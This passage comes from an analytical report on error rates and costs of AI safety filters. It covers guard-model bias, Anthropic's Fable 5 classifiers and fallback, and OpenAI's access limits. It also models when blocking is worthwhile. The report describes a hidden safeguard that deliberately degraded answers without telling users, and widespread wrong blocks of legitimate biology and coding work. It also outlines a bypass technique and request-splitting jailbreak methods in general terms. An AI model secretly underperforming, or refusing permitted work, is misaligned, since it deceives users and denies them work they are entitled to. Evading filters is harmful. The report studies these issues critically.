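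The evidence on identity is harder to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues found that all three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than sentences mentioning cisgender people (38% against 22% for Llama Guard), and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences mentioning them, compared with 26% for other regions. All the rates are high because the test sentences had already been flagged by at least one older filter.

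A list of sexual words also matched 99% of the sentences about Central Americans. Many of these sentences were probably sexual, and the guard models may have reacted to that rather than to the nationality. The researchers also had two annotators review a smaller sample, which they had deliberately filled with sentences on which the systems disagreed. The annotators would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged in it. This suggests that many flags were wrong, but the 91% isn't an error rate because of how the sample was chosen.

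Error rates also vary by topic. In SSP-Bench, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. RefusalBench shows that the task can matter as much as the subject. On harmless prompts about ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of those about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme, so an average false positive rate would be of little use to an enzyme designer.

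### What tests and platform records can each measure

The main advantage of a controlled test is that testers know the right answers beforehand. They can measure misses, which Meta's global reports cover only through prevalence, and compare filters on identical items, which the EU reports don't allow. They can also change one detail, such as the name of a protein, and see whether the decision changes. Platform researchers rarely get such clean comparisons, because the posts Meta removes differ in many ways from those it leaves up.

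Platform records are better than controlled tests at showing how often errors affect real people. Meta's precision figures come from a sample of actual removals, whereas a benchmark contains the prompts its creators thought of. Records also capture failures outside the classifier. A test of the matching software that removed the Colombian police cartoon would have shown it working correctly, because a reviewer made the mistake. Tests of model filters also leave out most of what happens after a block, including whether the user gives up, finds another way to ask or loses their account.

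## Errors observed in deployed model filters

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, probably has the best-documented filter of any model in everyday use. In less than three months, Anthropic launched the filter with a wide safety margin, made a hidden part of it visible, tightened it after researchers found a way around it, and loosened it for biology and then for cybersecurity. Most of the figures Anthropic published measure how often the filter fired, so they are not error rates.

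### A launch with a wide safety margin

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but it had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

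Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The change was greatest in biology. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at launch Fable 5's filters sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate many legitimate users, but preferred it to holding back the whole model for weeks or months while refining the classifier.

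According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and a single flag is enough to count it, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% flag rate in the Constitutional Classifiers++ trial. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The true share could be higher, because someone who asks one biology question often asks another. Like any flag rate, the 5% includes correct flags.

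In a small outside test from the first weeks, blocking varied widely by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 questions in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

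The overall result, 43 blocks or 36%, depends entirely on the choice of subjects, so it can't be used to estimate the block rate in ordinary traffic. The biology result is more robust than its small sample suggests, since a filter that blocked 80% of such questions would block 15 in a row less than 4% of the time. With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the filter was clearly not separating textbook biology from research.

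Users have also complained about types of failure that exam questions don't cover. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Since the filter let through all the exam questions on computer security, the cybersecurity classifier may have been more likely to flag practical tasks than factual questions. Lee's account isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

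At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. This traffic is better evidence of filter errors than complaints are. Since September, however, eligible business customers have been able to use the newer Fable 5.1 without having their traffic kept, so Anthropic may see fewer of the mistakes that affect them.

### A safeguard that users could not see

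Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, and this one did not notify users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the 319-page system card described it in a single paragraph. The model would still answer, but its answers would be deliberately weakened. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reproduced the original wording, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

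Those two percentages show that the 0.03% average understates the effect on the affected organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the interventions, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of the answers they received. They were probably heavier users than most, which would lower the share, but it would still be many times 0.03%.

AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, includes Anthropic's full explanation. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can have a narrower target.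 Anthropic said the narrower target had allowed it to launch quickly "with very few false positives". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The trade-off is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim about false positives. A user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard or the model was responsible. A hidden safeguard produces almost no appeals, so any record built on complaints would include almost none of its errors, however many it made.

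### More wrong blocks after a bypass

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier.

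The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

By Anthropic's account, the benefit of the extra blocking was modest. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The Amazon technique reached only the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be harmful. The extra blocking may still be worthwhile if someone could have extended the technique to something more dangerous. But it also blocked programmers fixing ordinary bugs, who could do little except complain or use another model. A single well-documented miss took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, so Anthropic has a strong reason to accept many wrong blocks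 to avoid another.

### What the 85% and 60% reductions measure

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier on new examples, and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in testing. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework should have seen fewer fallbacks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the update reached the company's own apps and developer platform on August 6, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. For a while, the same question could have had different results on different platforms.

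An 85% cut in fallbacks can accompany very different changes in errors. In the hypothetical cases below, the old filter flags 1,000 biology requests and the new one flags 150 of them.

| Case | Correct flags, before and after | Wrong flags, before and after | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct flags kept | 100 → 100 | 900 → 50 | 0 |
| Some correct flags lost | 100 → 60 | 900 → 90 | 40 |
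| Few correct flags to begin with | 10 → 10 | 990 → 140 | 0 |

Wrong flags fall by 94%, 90% and 86% in the three cases, but in the second the filter also misses 40 requests it should have caught. If the new classifier lost no correct flags, every flag that disappeared was wrong, and at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were false positives. Anthropic came close to saying that no correct flags were lost. It verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could describe a recall of 99% or of 85%. Anthropic also gave no starting figure for the reduction, just as Meta gave none for its 75% cut in enforcement mistakes, so readers can't tell how many wrong fallbacks remain.

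Anthropic later described the same improvement more narrowly. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 1 announcement of the next version, states that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. If both figures are right and cover the same traffic, either correct flags also fell by 85% or they were a tiny part of the total from the start. The second seems more likely because the launch filter was so broad, but one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

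The September announcement also gave a figure for cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, and part of the drop came from a change in the rules, as with YouTube's gambling policy. Fable 5.1 was allowed to search software for vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not, so a request to check a program for weaknesses was correctly flagged in August but permitted in September.

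Figures for Opus 5 help separate the effect of the rule change from that of the safety margin. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers would intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's, which is separate from the biology figure. The Opus 5 system card describes its cybersecurity safeguards as matching Fable 5's except that they permit searching source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 permits this too, but its interventions fell by only 60%. For every 100 interventions on Fable 5, there would be about 40 on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5.

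The two estimates come from different tests, so the ratio is rough. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the wider safety margin Anthropic kept on Fable 5.1 because it is more capable at cybersecurity. The filter therefore blocks some work on Fable 5.1 that it would allow on Opus 5, even though the written rules are nearly the same.

As models improve, broad filters are also spreading to cheaper models. Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but Anthropic gave its successor, Opus 5.5, biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Anthropic is keeping strong safeguards in both fields for the general public and expanding the verification programs through which approved organizations can use Mythos. These programs will make later flag rates harder to interpret, because when a virologist moves to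 a version with fewer restrictions, Fable's fallbacks decline even though its classifier has not improved.

Fallback counts from live traffic also fall if the people who trigger fallbacks leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Tests on a fixed set of requests avoid this problem.

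### What a wrongly flagged user sees and pays

Anthropic's own apps notify users of a switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Returning to Fable may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to rephrase the request or send it to a weaker model.

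Switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 may make almost no difference for an everyday question, since Opus 5 is a capable model, but it matters more for difficult work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. A scientist whose request is wrongly sent to Opus 5 still gets an answer, but the analysis may fail where Fable 5.1 would have succeeded.

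Developers who build products on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that each request must include the setting, and that features such as retry buttons can silently omit it. A flagged request without the setting ends in a refusal. If the setting is included and the filter acts before any text appears, the stream begins with the weaker model's answer. The developer can find the switch in the usage record, but the product's customers will know only if the developer tells them, so many wrong flags in such products probably never reach Anthropic as complaints.

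Anthropic has changed how it bills for blocked requests since the launch. In June, it did not charge for the input when the filter blocked a request before any output. As of September, it does charge if the block came from the classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since attackers may send thousands of variations to find one that works. Early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, remain free. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far. The customer always pays extra for the fallback answer, minus a credit for loading the conversation into the second model.

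Suppose a researcher on a pay-per-use plan sends 100,000 tokens of text about immunology, roughly the length of a novel, to Fable 5.1, and the biology classifier blocks the request immediately. At the list price of $10 per million input tokens, the researcher pays $1 for the blocked request and then pays for the Opus answer as well. A single charge is trivial, but the total becomes noticeable if an automated program sends such requests all day.

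Anthropic notes that the three categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates, but doesn't give the rates. This is surprising for biology, where the launch filter blocked almost everything. The August update may have greatly improved that filter, or the cybersecurity classifier may be worse. Anthropic's definition of a false positive also lowers the rate, because it counts flagging an honest virologist's request as correct. Anthropic still charges the virologist for that request.

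### OpenAI's limits on access

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards put more weight on who the user is. In February 2026, it began a program that gives people who establish their identity and purpose broader access for defensive work. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted them.

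The consequences of a flag also differ. On OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests to its models, classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity across a customer's traffic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. A customer who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. If the customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organization. With identifiers, OpenAI can limit the action to one user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain.

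Errors under such a threshold mainly affect people whose normal work looks suspicious, like the virologist in the earlier example about account reviews, but they can also affect those people's colleagues. If OpenAI suspended a 500-person company for a week over one employee's authorized security test, the record might contain only a few dozen flagged requests.

OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Even if that portion were smaller than Anthropic's, OpenAI's errors could cause more lost work. An OpenAI suspension leaves the customer without the model, while an Anthropic fallback moves one conversation to a weaker model. The two companies' flag rates would therefore be a poor way to compare the lost work their errors cause, even if both published them.

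OpenAI's Trusted Access reduces these errors only within the scope of each approval. Approval for the Daybreak Blue tier covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, so someone approved for one project can still trigger the ordinary safeguards in another. The more permissive Daybreak Red tier needs separate approval. Comparable figures for Google's and Microsoft's filters are hard to find, so most public evidence on deployed filters comes from Anthropic.

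### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic discloses more about accounts. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic had listed 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The table adds Facebook's account terminations in the EU for comparison.

| | Accounts banned | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored on appeal, as a share of all bans |
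|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second half of 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |
| Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

A ban applies to a person's whole account rather than to a single output. The grounds include harmful requests, breaches of the consumer or commercial terms, and use from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, so some banned accounts may never have triggered an output filter. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and bans on such accounts would resemble Facebook's removal of fake profiles more than a wrong block in a conversation about biology. This resemblance could explain why the two companies have similar appeal rates, but the similarity could also be a coincidence.

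Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods, and Anthropic does not break them down by reason. Child safety can account for very few of them. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, which would be about 0.1% of bans even if every report had led to a separate ban. Fable 5 is also unlikely to have caused the increase, since it launched only three weeks before the period ended and was offline for most of that time. More users, more fake accounts and stricter enforcement are all possible causes.

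The success rate of appeals may have tripled because a larger share of bans was wrong, because reviewers became more generous, or because Anthropic banned more people for reasons they could easily disprove, such as their location. Timing may also have contributed. If Anthropic decided many of the late 2025 appeals only in 2026, the first rate would be too low and the second too high. The steady appeal rate doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because successful appeals are such a small share of all appeals that tripling them, relative to bans, would raise the appeal rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

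If most of the reversals corrected real mistakes, Anthropic restored tens of thousands of wrongly banned accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with fewer than 2,000 in the previous half-year. If 37% of wrongly banned users appealed, the rate estimated earlier for wrongful removals on Facebook, Anthropic wrongly banned about 114,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 1% of all the accounts it banned. That estimate is uncertain because people who lose a chatbot account can often open another or switch to a competitor, so they have less reason to appeal than people who lose years of photographs and contacts.

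## Estimating the cost of false positives and false negatives

AI companies publish some flag rates, attack results and ban counts, but not how many wrong blocks and misses a filter makes on the same live traffic. Any estimate of the harm from these errors therefore has to combine a few measured rates with assumptions. The estimate below starts with the number of errors and then covers the harm from each kind.

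### Errors in a billion exchanges a day

Suppose a chatbot service handles a billion exchanges a day, a modest assumption for the largest services. Panto, citing an OpenAI paper, reports that ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. According to CTV News, OpenAI has since passed a billion active users.

Suppose also that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful in the way the filter is meant to catch, and that the filter has a recall of 95%. Both numbers are guesses. The false positive rate of 0.05% has a better basis. It is the flag rate from Anthropic's shadow deployment, which is an upper limit on that filter's false positive rate. The first column of figures below shows the result, and each of the other columns changes one input.

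| Per day, out of a billion exchanges | First estimate | Higher false positive rate | More harmful traffic | Much more harmful traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 in 100 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Right blocks | 9,500 | 9,500 | 950,000 | 76 million |
| Misses | 500 | 500 | 50,000 | 4 million |
| Wrong blocks | 500,000 | 3.8 million | 500,000 | 460,000 |
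| Precision | 1.9% | 0.25% | 66% | 99.4% |

In the first estimate, the filter blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. To match the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook, its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 530, to about one in a million. It would then wrongly block about 940 exchanges a day. The 0.38% in the second column is the flag rate of Anthropic's 2025 system.

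The 8% base rate comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical behavior before it happens. The benchmark uses 8% as a realistic rate of malicious queries. That figure must include misuse much milder than weapons. Precision in that column is very high because of the assumed false positive rate. No monitor in the benchmark reached 70% precision while catching at least three quarters of the bad cases.

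The two higher base rates are too high for a weapons filter. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful and the filter caught 95% of those, its correct flags alone would make up 0.095% of traffic, but Anthropic's filter flagged only 0.05% in total. At 95% recall, at most about 1 exchange in 1,900 could have been harmful. The higher base rates are more plausible for filters that cover fraud, harassment or misuse in general.

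### When a block is worth its errors

A precision of 1.9% sounds terrible, but whether it is acceptable depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrong block and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, since it does damage only if the exchange was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

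*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss costs 999 times as much as a wrong block, the company should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule and noted that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio affects the decision.

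The same reasoning applies to a whole filter. In the first estimate, the filter is better than none if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrong block. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, a miss would have to do 400 times as much harm as a wrong block.

A filter can pass that test and still be too strict. Suppose loosening it would halve wrong blocks from 500,000 to 250,000 and lower recall from 95% to 90%. The stricter setting would catch 500 more harmful exchanges but make 250,000 more wrong blocks, so it would be justified only if a miss did at least 500 times as much harm as a wrong block. Companies that publish only averages leave out the figures needed for this comparison.

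The rule also requires *p* to be a real probability, which a classifier's score often isn't. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, although harmful ones are far rarer in use. Elkan showed how to correct a score for a new base rate. After training on equal numbers, the correction is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *b* / (1 − *b*),

where *s* is the score and *b* the base rate in live traffic. With 1 harmful exchange in 100,000, a score of 99% corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%. This assumes that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in training as in use, which is optimistic when attackers are trying to look harmless.

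A company can also send a doubtful exchange for another check. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) includes this option in a cost model for filtering poisoned documents, which attackers plant where a language model will look things up. If the extra check is always right, it is the best choice when it costs less than both the expected cost of blocking and the expected cost of allowing. A cheap automated check meets this condition for many exchanges, but a human review that costs more than a wrong block never does.

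That paper treats the ratio of C_FN to C_FP as a decision for whoever governs the system, and illustrates it with values from 1 to 20. Even at 20, the filter in the first estimate would do more harm than it prevented. A company that runs such a filter is implicitly judging that a miss is much more than 20 times as bad as a false positive, which is reasonable for biological weapons but much less so for rude jokes.

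### What a wrong block costs

No study appears to estimate the cost of wrongly blocking a chatbot's output, but surveys of how much users value chatbots offer a rough starting point. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked about 2,000 US adults in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Users would have needed $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11.40. A July update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found slightly lower individual valuations.

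Panto's figures work out to about 26 messages per user per week, or 112 a month. Dividing the monthly values by 112 gives about $1.11 per exchange at the mean and $0.10 at the median. These estimates are crude because they combine Americans' valuations of all chatbots in 2026 with worldwide use of ChatGPT in 2025. The survey respondents used 2.6 products on average, so the true value per exchange may be lower. The choices in the survey were also hypothetical.

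Completely losing 500,000 exchanges a day, at $1.11 each, would cost users about $560,000. If nine in ten users got what they wanted by rephrasing, the cost would fall to about $56,000. But if one wrong block in 100 cost a professional $100 of working time, those 5,000 blocks would add $500,000. All three figures rest on assumptions, but they suggest that the total depends heavily on a small number of expensive errors. The filters tested so far make many of their errors on scientific work.

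Users' behavior after a refusal also indicates its cost. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used this randomness to compare what users did next after near-identical prompts in public logs from 15 models. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect.

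Matching greatly changed the results. In the raw data, for example, users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to about 3 points after adjustment because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. The study is a limited guide to current filters because its models are old (the largest effect was for GPT-4 from March 2023) and it covers refusals of risky prompts. Many of those refusals were presumably correct. The study also measures only whether people left the conversation, not what they lost.

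A refusal's wording also affects how badly users react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Explanations cost the company almost nothing, though they may have to be vague on dangerous subjects.

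A wrong block can harm the user. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals and people who use language models for support. It mentions reports that refusals in this setting have caused real-world harm. Someone in distress who gets a refusal may not try again, so a filter on such conversations needs a much higher C_FP than one on homework questions.

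### How fallback changes the threshold

Fallback lowers C_FP because the user still gets an answer. On the scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 succeeded 45% less often than Fable 5.1, so wrongly falling back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 on such work might cost about 45% as much as a refusal. On an everyday question, it might cost almost nothing. If a refusal costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the rule sets the blocking threshold at 0.1%. Fallback lowers that threshold to 0.045% for the scientific work and much further for the everyday question.

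*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) applied similar reasoning to a language model system in medicine, where a classifier predicted which answers users would reject. The researchers chose a strict threshold for withholding an answer, which produced only three false positives in the test set. They accepted many more false positives when only adding a warning, so that they could find 94% to 99% of the answers that users rejected.

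This supports the wide safety margin on Fable 5, within limits. If fallback makes each error a tenth as harmful but the company makes ten times as many errors, users as a group are no better off. Fallback may also reduce the benefit of a correct flag, because a malicious user still gets an answer from the weaker model. Fallback works only if that model is much less useful for the harmful task but nearly as useful for harmless ones.

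### What a miss costs

C_FN should include only the harm that blocking would have prevented. Elkan warned against measuring costs from different starting points, using a well-known dataset about bank loans. Its cost table charged the bank for turning away a good customer and nothing for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A similar mistake would be to charge a miss with the full cost of an attack that would have happened anyway. A simple way to avoid this is

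C_FN = (increase in the chance of harm caused by the answer) × (size of the harm).

The first term is close to zero if the same help is easy to find elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found that several weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities that led to Fable 5's suspension. But in biology, Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, the harm from a wrong block and from a miss is very different in biology than in routine cybersecurity, and using one threshold for both fields would be a mistake.

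The model's own refusals also reduce the benefit of a filter. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway. Suppose the model would have refused 80% of the 9,500 harmful exchanges that the filter catches in the first estimate. The filter would then prevent only 1,900 harmful answers a day, with 263 wrong blocks for each harmful answer prevented instead of 53.

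An attacker who gets past a filter may still get a worse answer than the model would normally give. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that hide a request by splitting it into pieces and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods suggests that better ones could preserve more of the model's ability.

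The size of the harm is easiest to estimate for fraud. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, or about $40,000 per complaint. C_FN would be $400 if one missed exchange in 100 led to an additional fraud of that size, and $40 if one in 1,000 did. Both rates are assumptions. Many victims never file a complaint, and scammers can often write the same message without AI.

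*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine models, AI available at the time increased the risk. Human experts assessed only one scenario, and their estimates of the increase were, at the highest, more than ten times those of language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Converting a yearly loss into a cost per false negative would also require knowing how many exchanges contribute to an attack.

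In one experiment on biological risk, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Of those with internet access only, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, so there was no sign that the mid-2025 models helped. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

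In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before participants saw the results of the wet lab trial and 0.2% afterward. When participants imagined a later trial in which language models made novices five times as successful, the median estimate was 0.7%.

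With several assumptions, we can turn that last estimate into a cost per miss. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7%, multiplied by a loss of $1 trillion, is an expected loss of $4 billion a year. If all of it came from the 3.65 million harmful exchanges a year that the first estimate implies without a filter, each would cost about $1,100. The real figure could be far from this, because the middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and an outbreak could do much more than $1 trillion in damage. Very few exchanges would lead to any harm, since most people who ask about weapons will never try to build one.

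A filter would probably prevent only part of this loss. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The second scenario also required developers to keep leading models closed, so the reduction can't be credited to the models' safeguards alone.

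The table shows how likely harm must be before a block is worthwhile, for these values of C_FN and three values of C_FP.

| Cost of a miss | Wrong block costs $0.10 | Wrong block costs $1 | Wrong block costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (1 miss in 1,000 leads to a fraud) | 0.25% | 2.4% | 71% |
| $400 (1 miss in 100 leads to a fraud) | 0.025% | 0.25% | 20% |
| $1,100 (outbreak forecast) | 0.009% | 0.09% | 8% |

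The thresholds range from about 1 in 11,000 to 71%, so a single total for the cost of filter errors would be of very little use. The first estimate's filter, at 1.9% precision, is better than no filter in five of the nine cases. It is worse in every case where a wrong block costs $100, even for the outbreak forecast. Access programs for verified scientists are therefore worth more than one would expect from their small number of users, because they prevent some of the most expensive wrong blocks.

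### Errors over many steps

An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may send hundreds of requests to finish one job. If the filter checks each of 200 steps separately, with a false positive rate *f* of 0.05% per step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − *f*)^200 = 1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5%.

At a false positive rate of 0.38% per step, a 200-step job would have a 53% chance of at least one false positive. A 1,000-step job at 0.05% would have a 39% chance. To keep the chance at 1% for 200 steps, the company would need a rate of about 0.005%, a tenth of the rate in the first estimate. A rate that seems negligible in a chat can therefore be a serious problem for an agent, particularly if a refusal ends the job and nobody notices for hours.

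In practice, the errors are often not independent, because the steps of a job usually concern the same subject and text that triggered the filter once may remain in the model's input at the next step. Suppose 1% of jobs concern virology, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of their steps and no steps in other jobs. The average is still 0.05% per step. Nearly every virology job would have at least one wrong block, and usually about ten, but only 1% of all jobs would be affected instead of 9.5%. The 9.5% estimate is therefore too high for most customers and far too low for a few.

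The same problem affects misses. A disguise that gets one step of a harmful job past the filter will often work on the other steps too, so the misses aren't independent. If they were, a job with ten revealing steps would escape a filter with a 50% chance of catching each one only about once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker can also break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so a filter that judges each step separately won't detect the task.

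Using two different kinds of classifier can make their errors more independent. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's activations. They found that its scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the two kinds blocked more attacks than combining two of the same kind.

### Which platform findings carry over

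Violating content makes up a different share of what platforms and model filters check, so a platform's precision can't predict a filter's. The share of all content removed in error is a better guide, although platforms have an easier mix of content to moderate. At Meta's rate, which is at most about 0.03%, the filter in the first estimate would wrongly block up to 300,000 outputs a day instead of 500,000.

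Simple comparisons of error counts between platforms and model filters are unreliable because the units differ. Meta counts pieces of content, whereas one wrong flag from a model filter can stop a long job. Meta also weights its prevalence measure by views, but a dangerous answer from a model may have only one reader, so a useful measure for model filters would have to weight misses by severity. Platform records are still a useful warning that errors can fall mostly on a few people or topics, as the large differences between policies and languages in Meta's data show.

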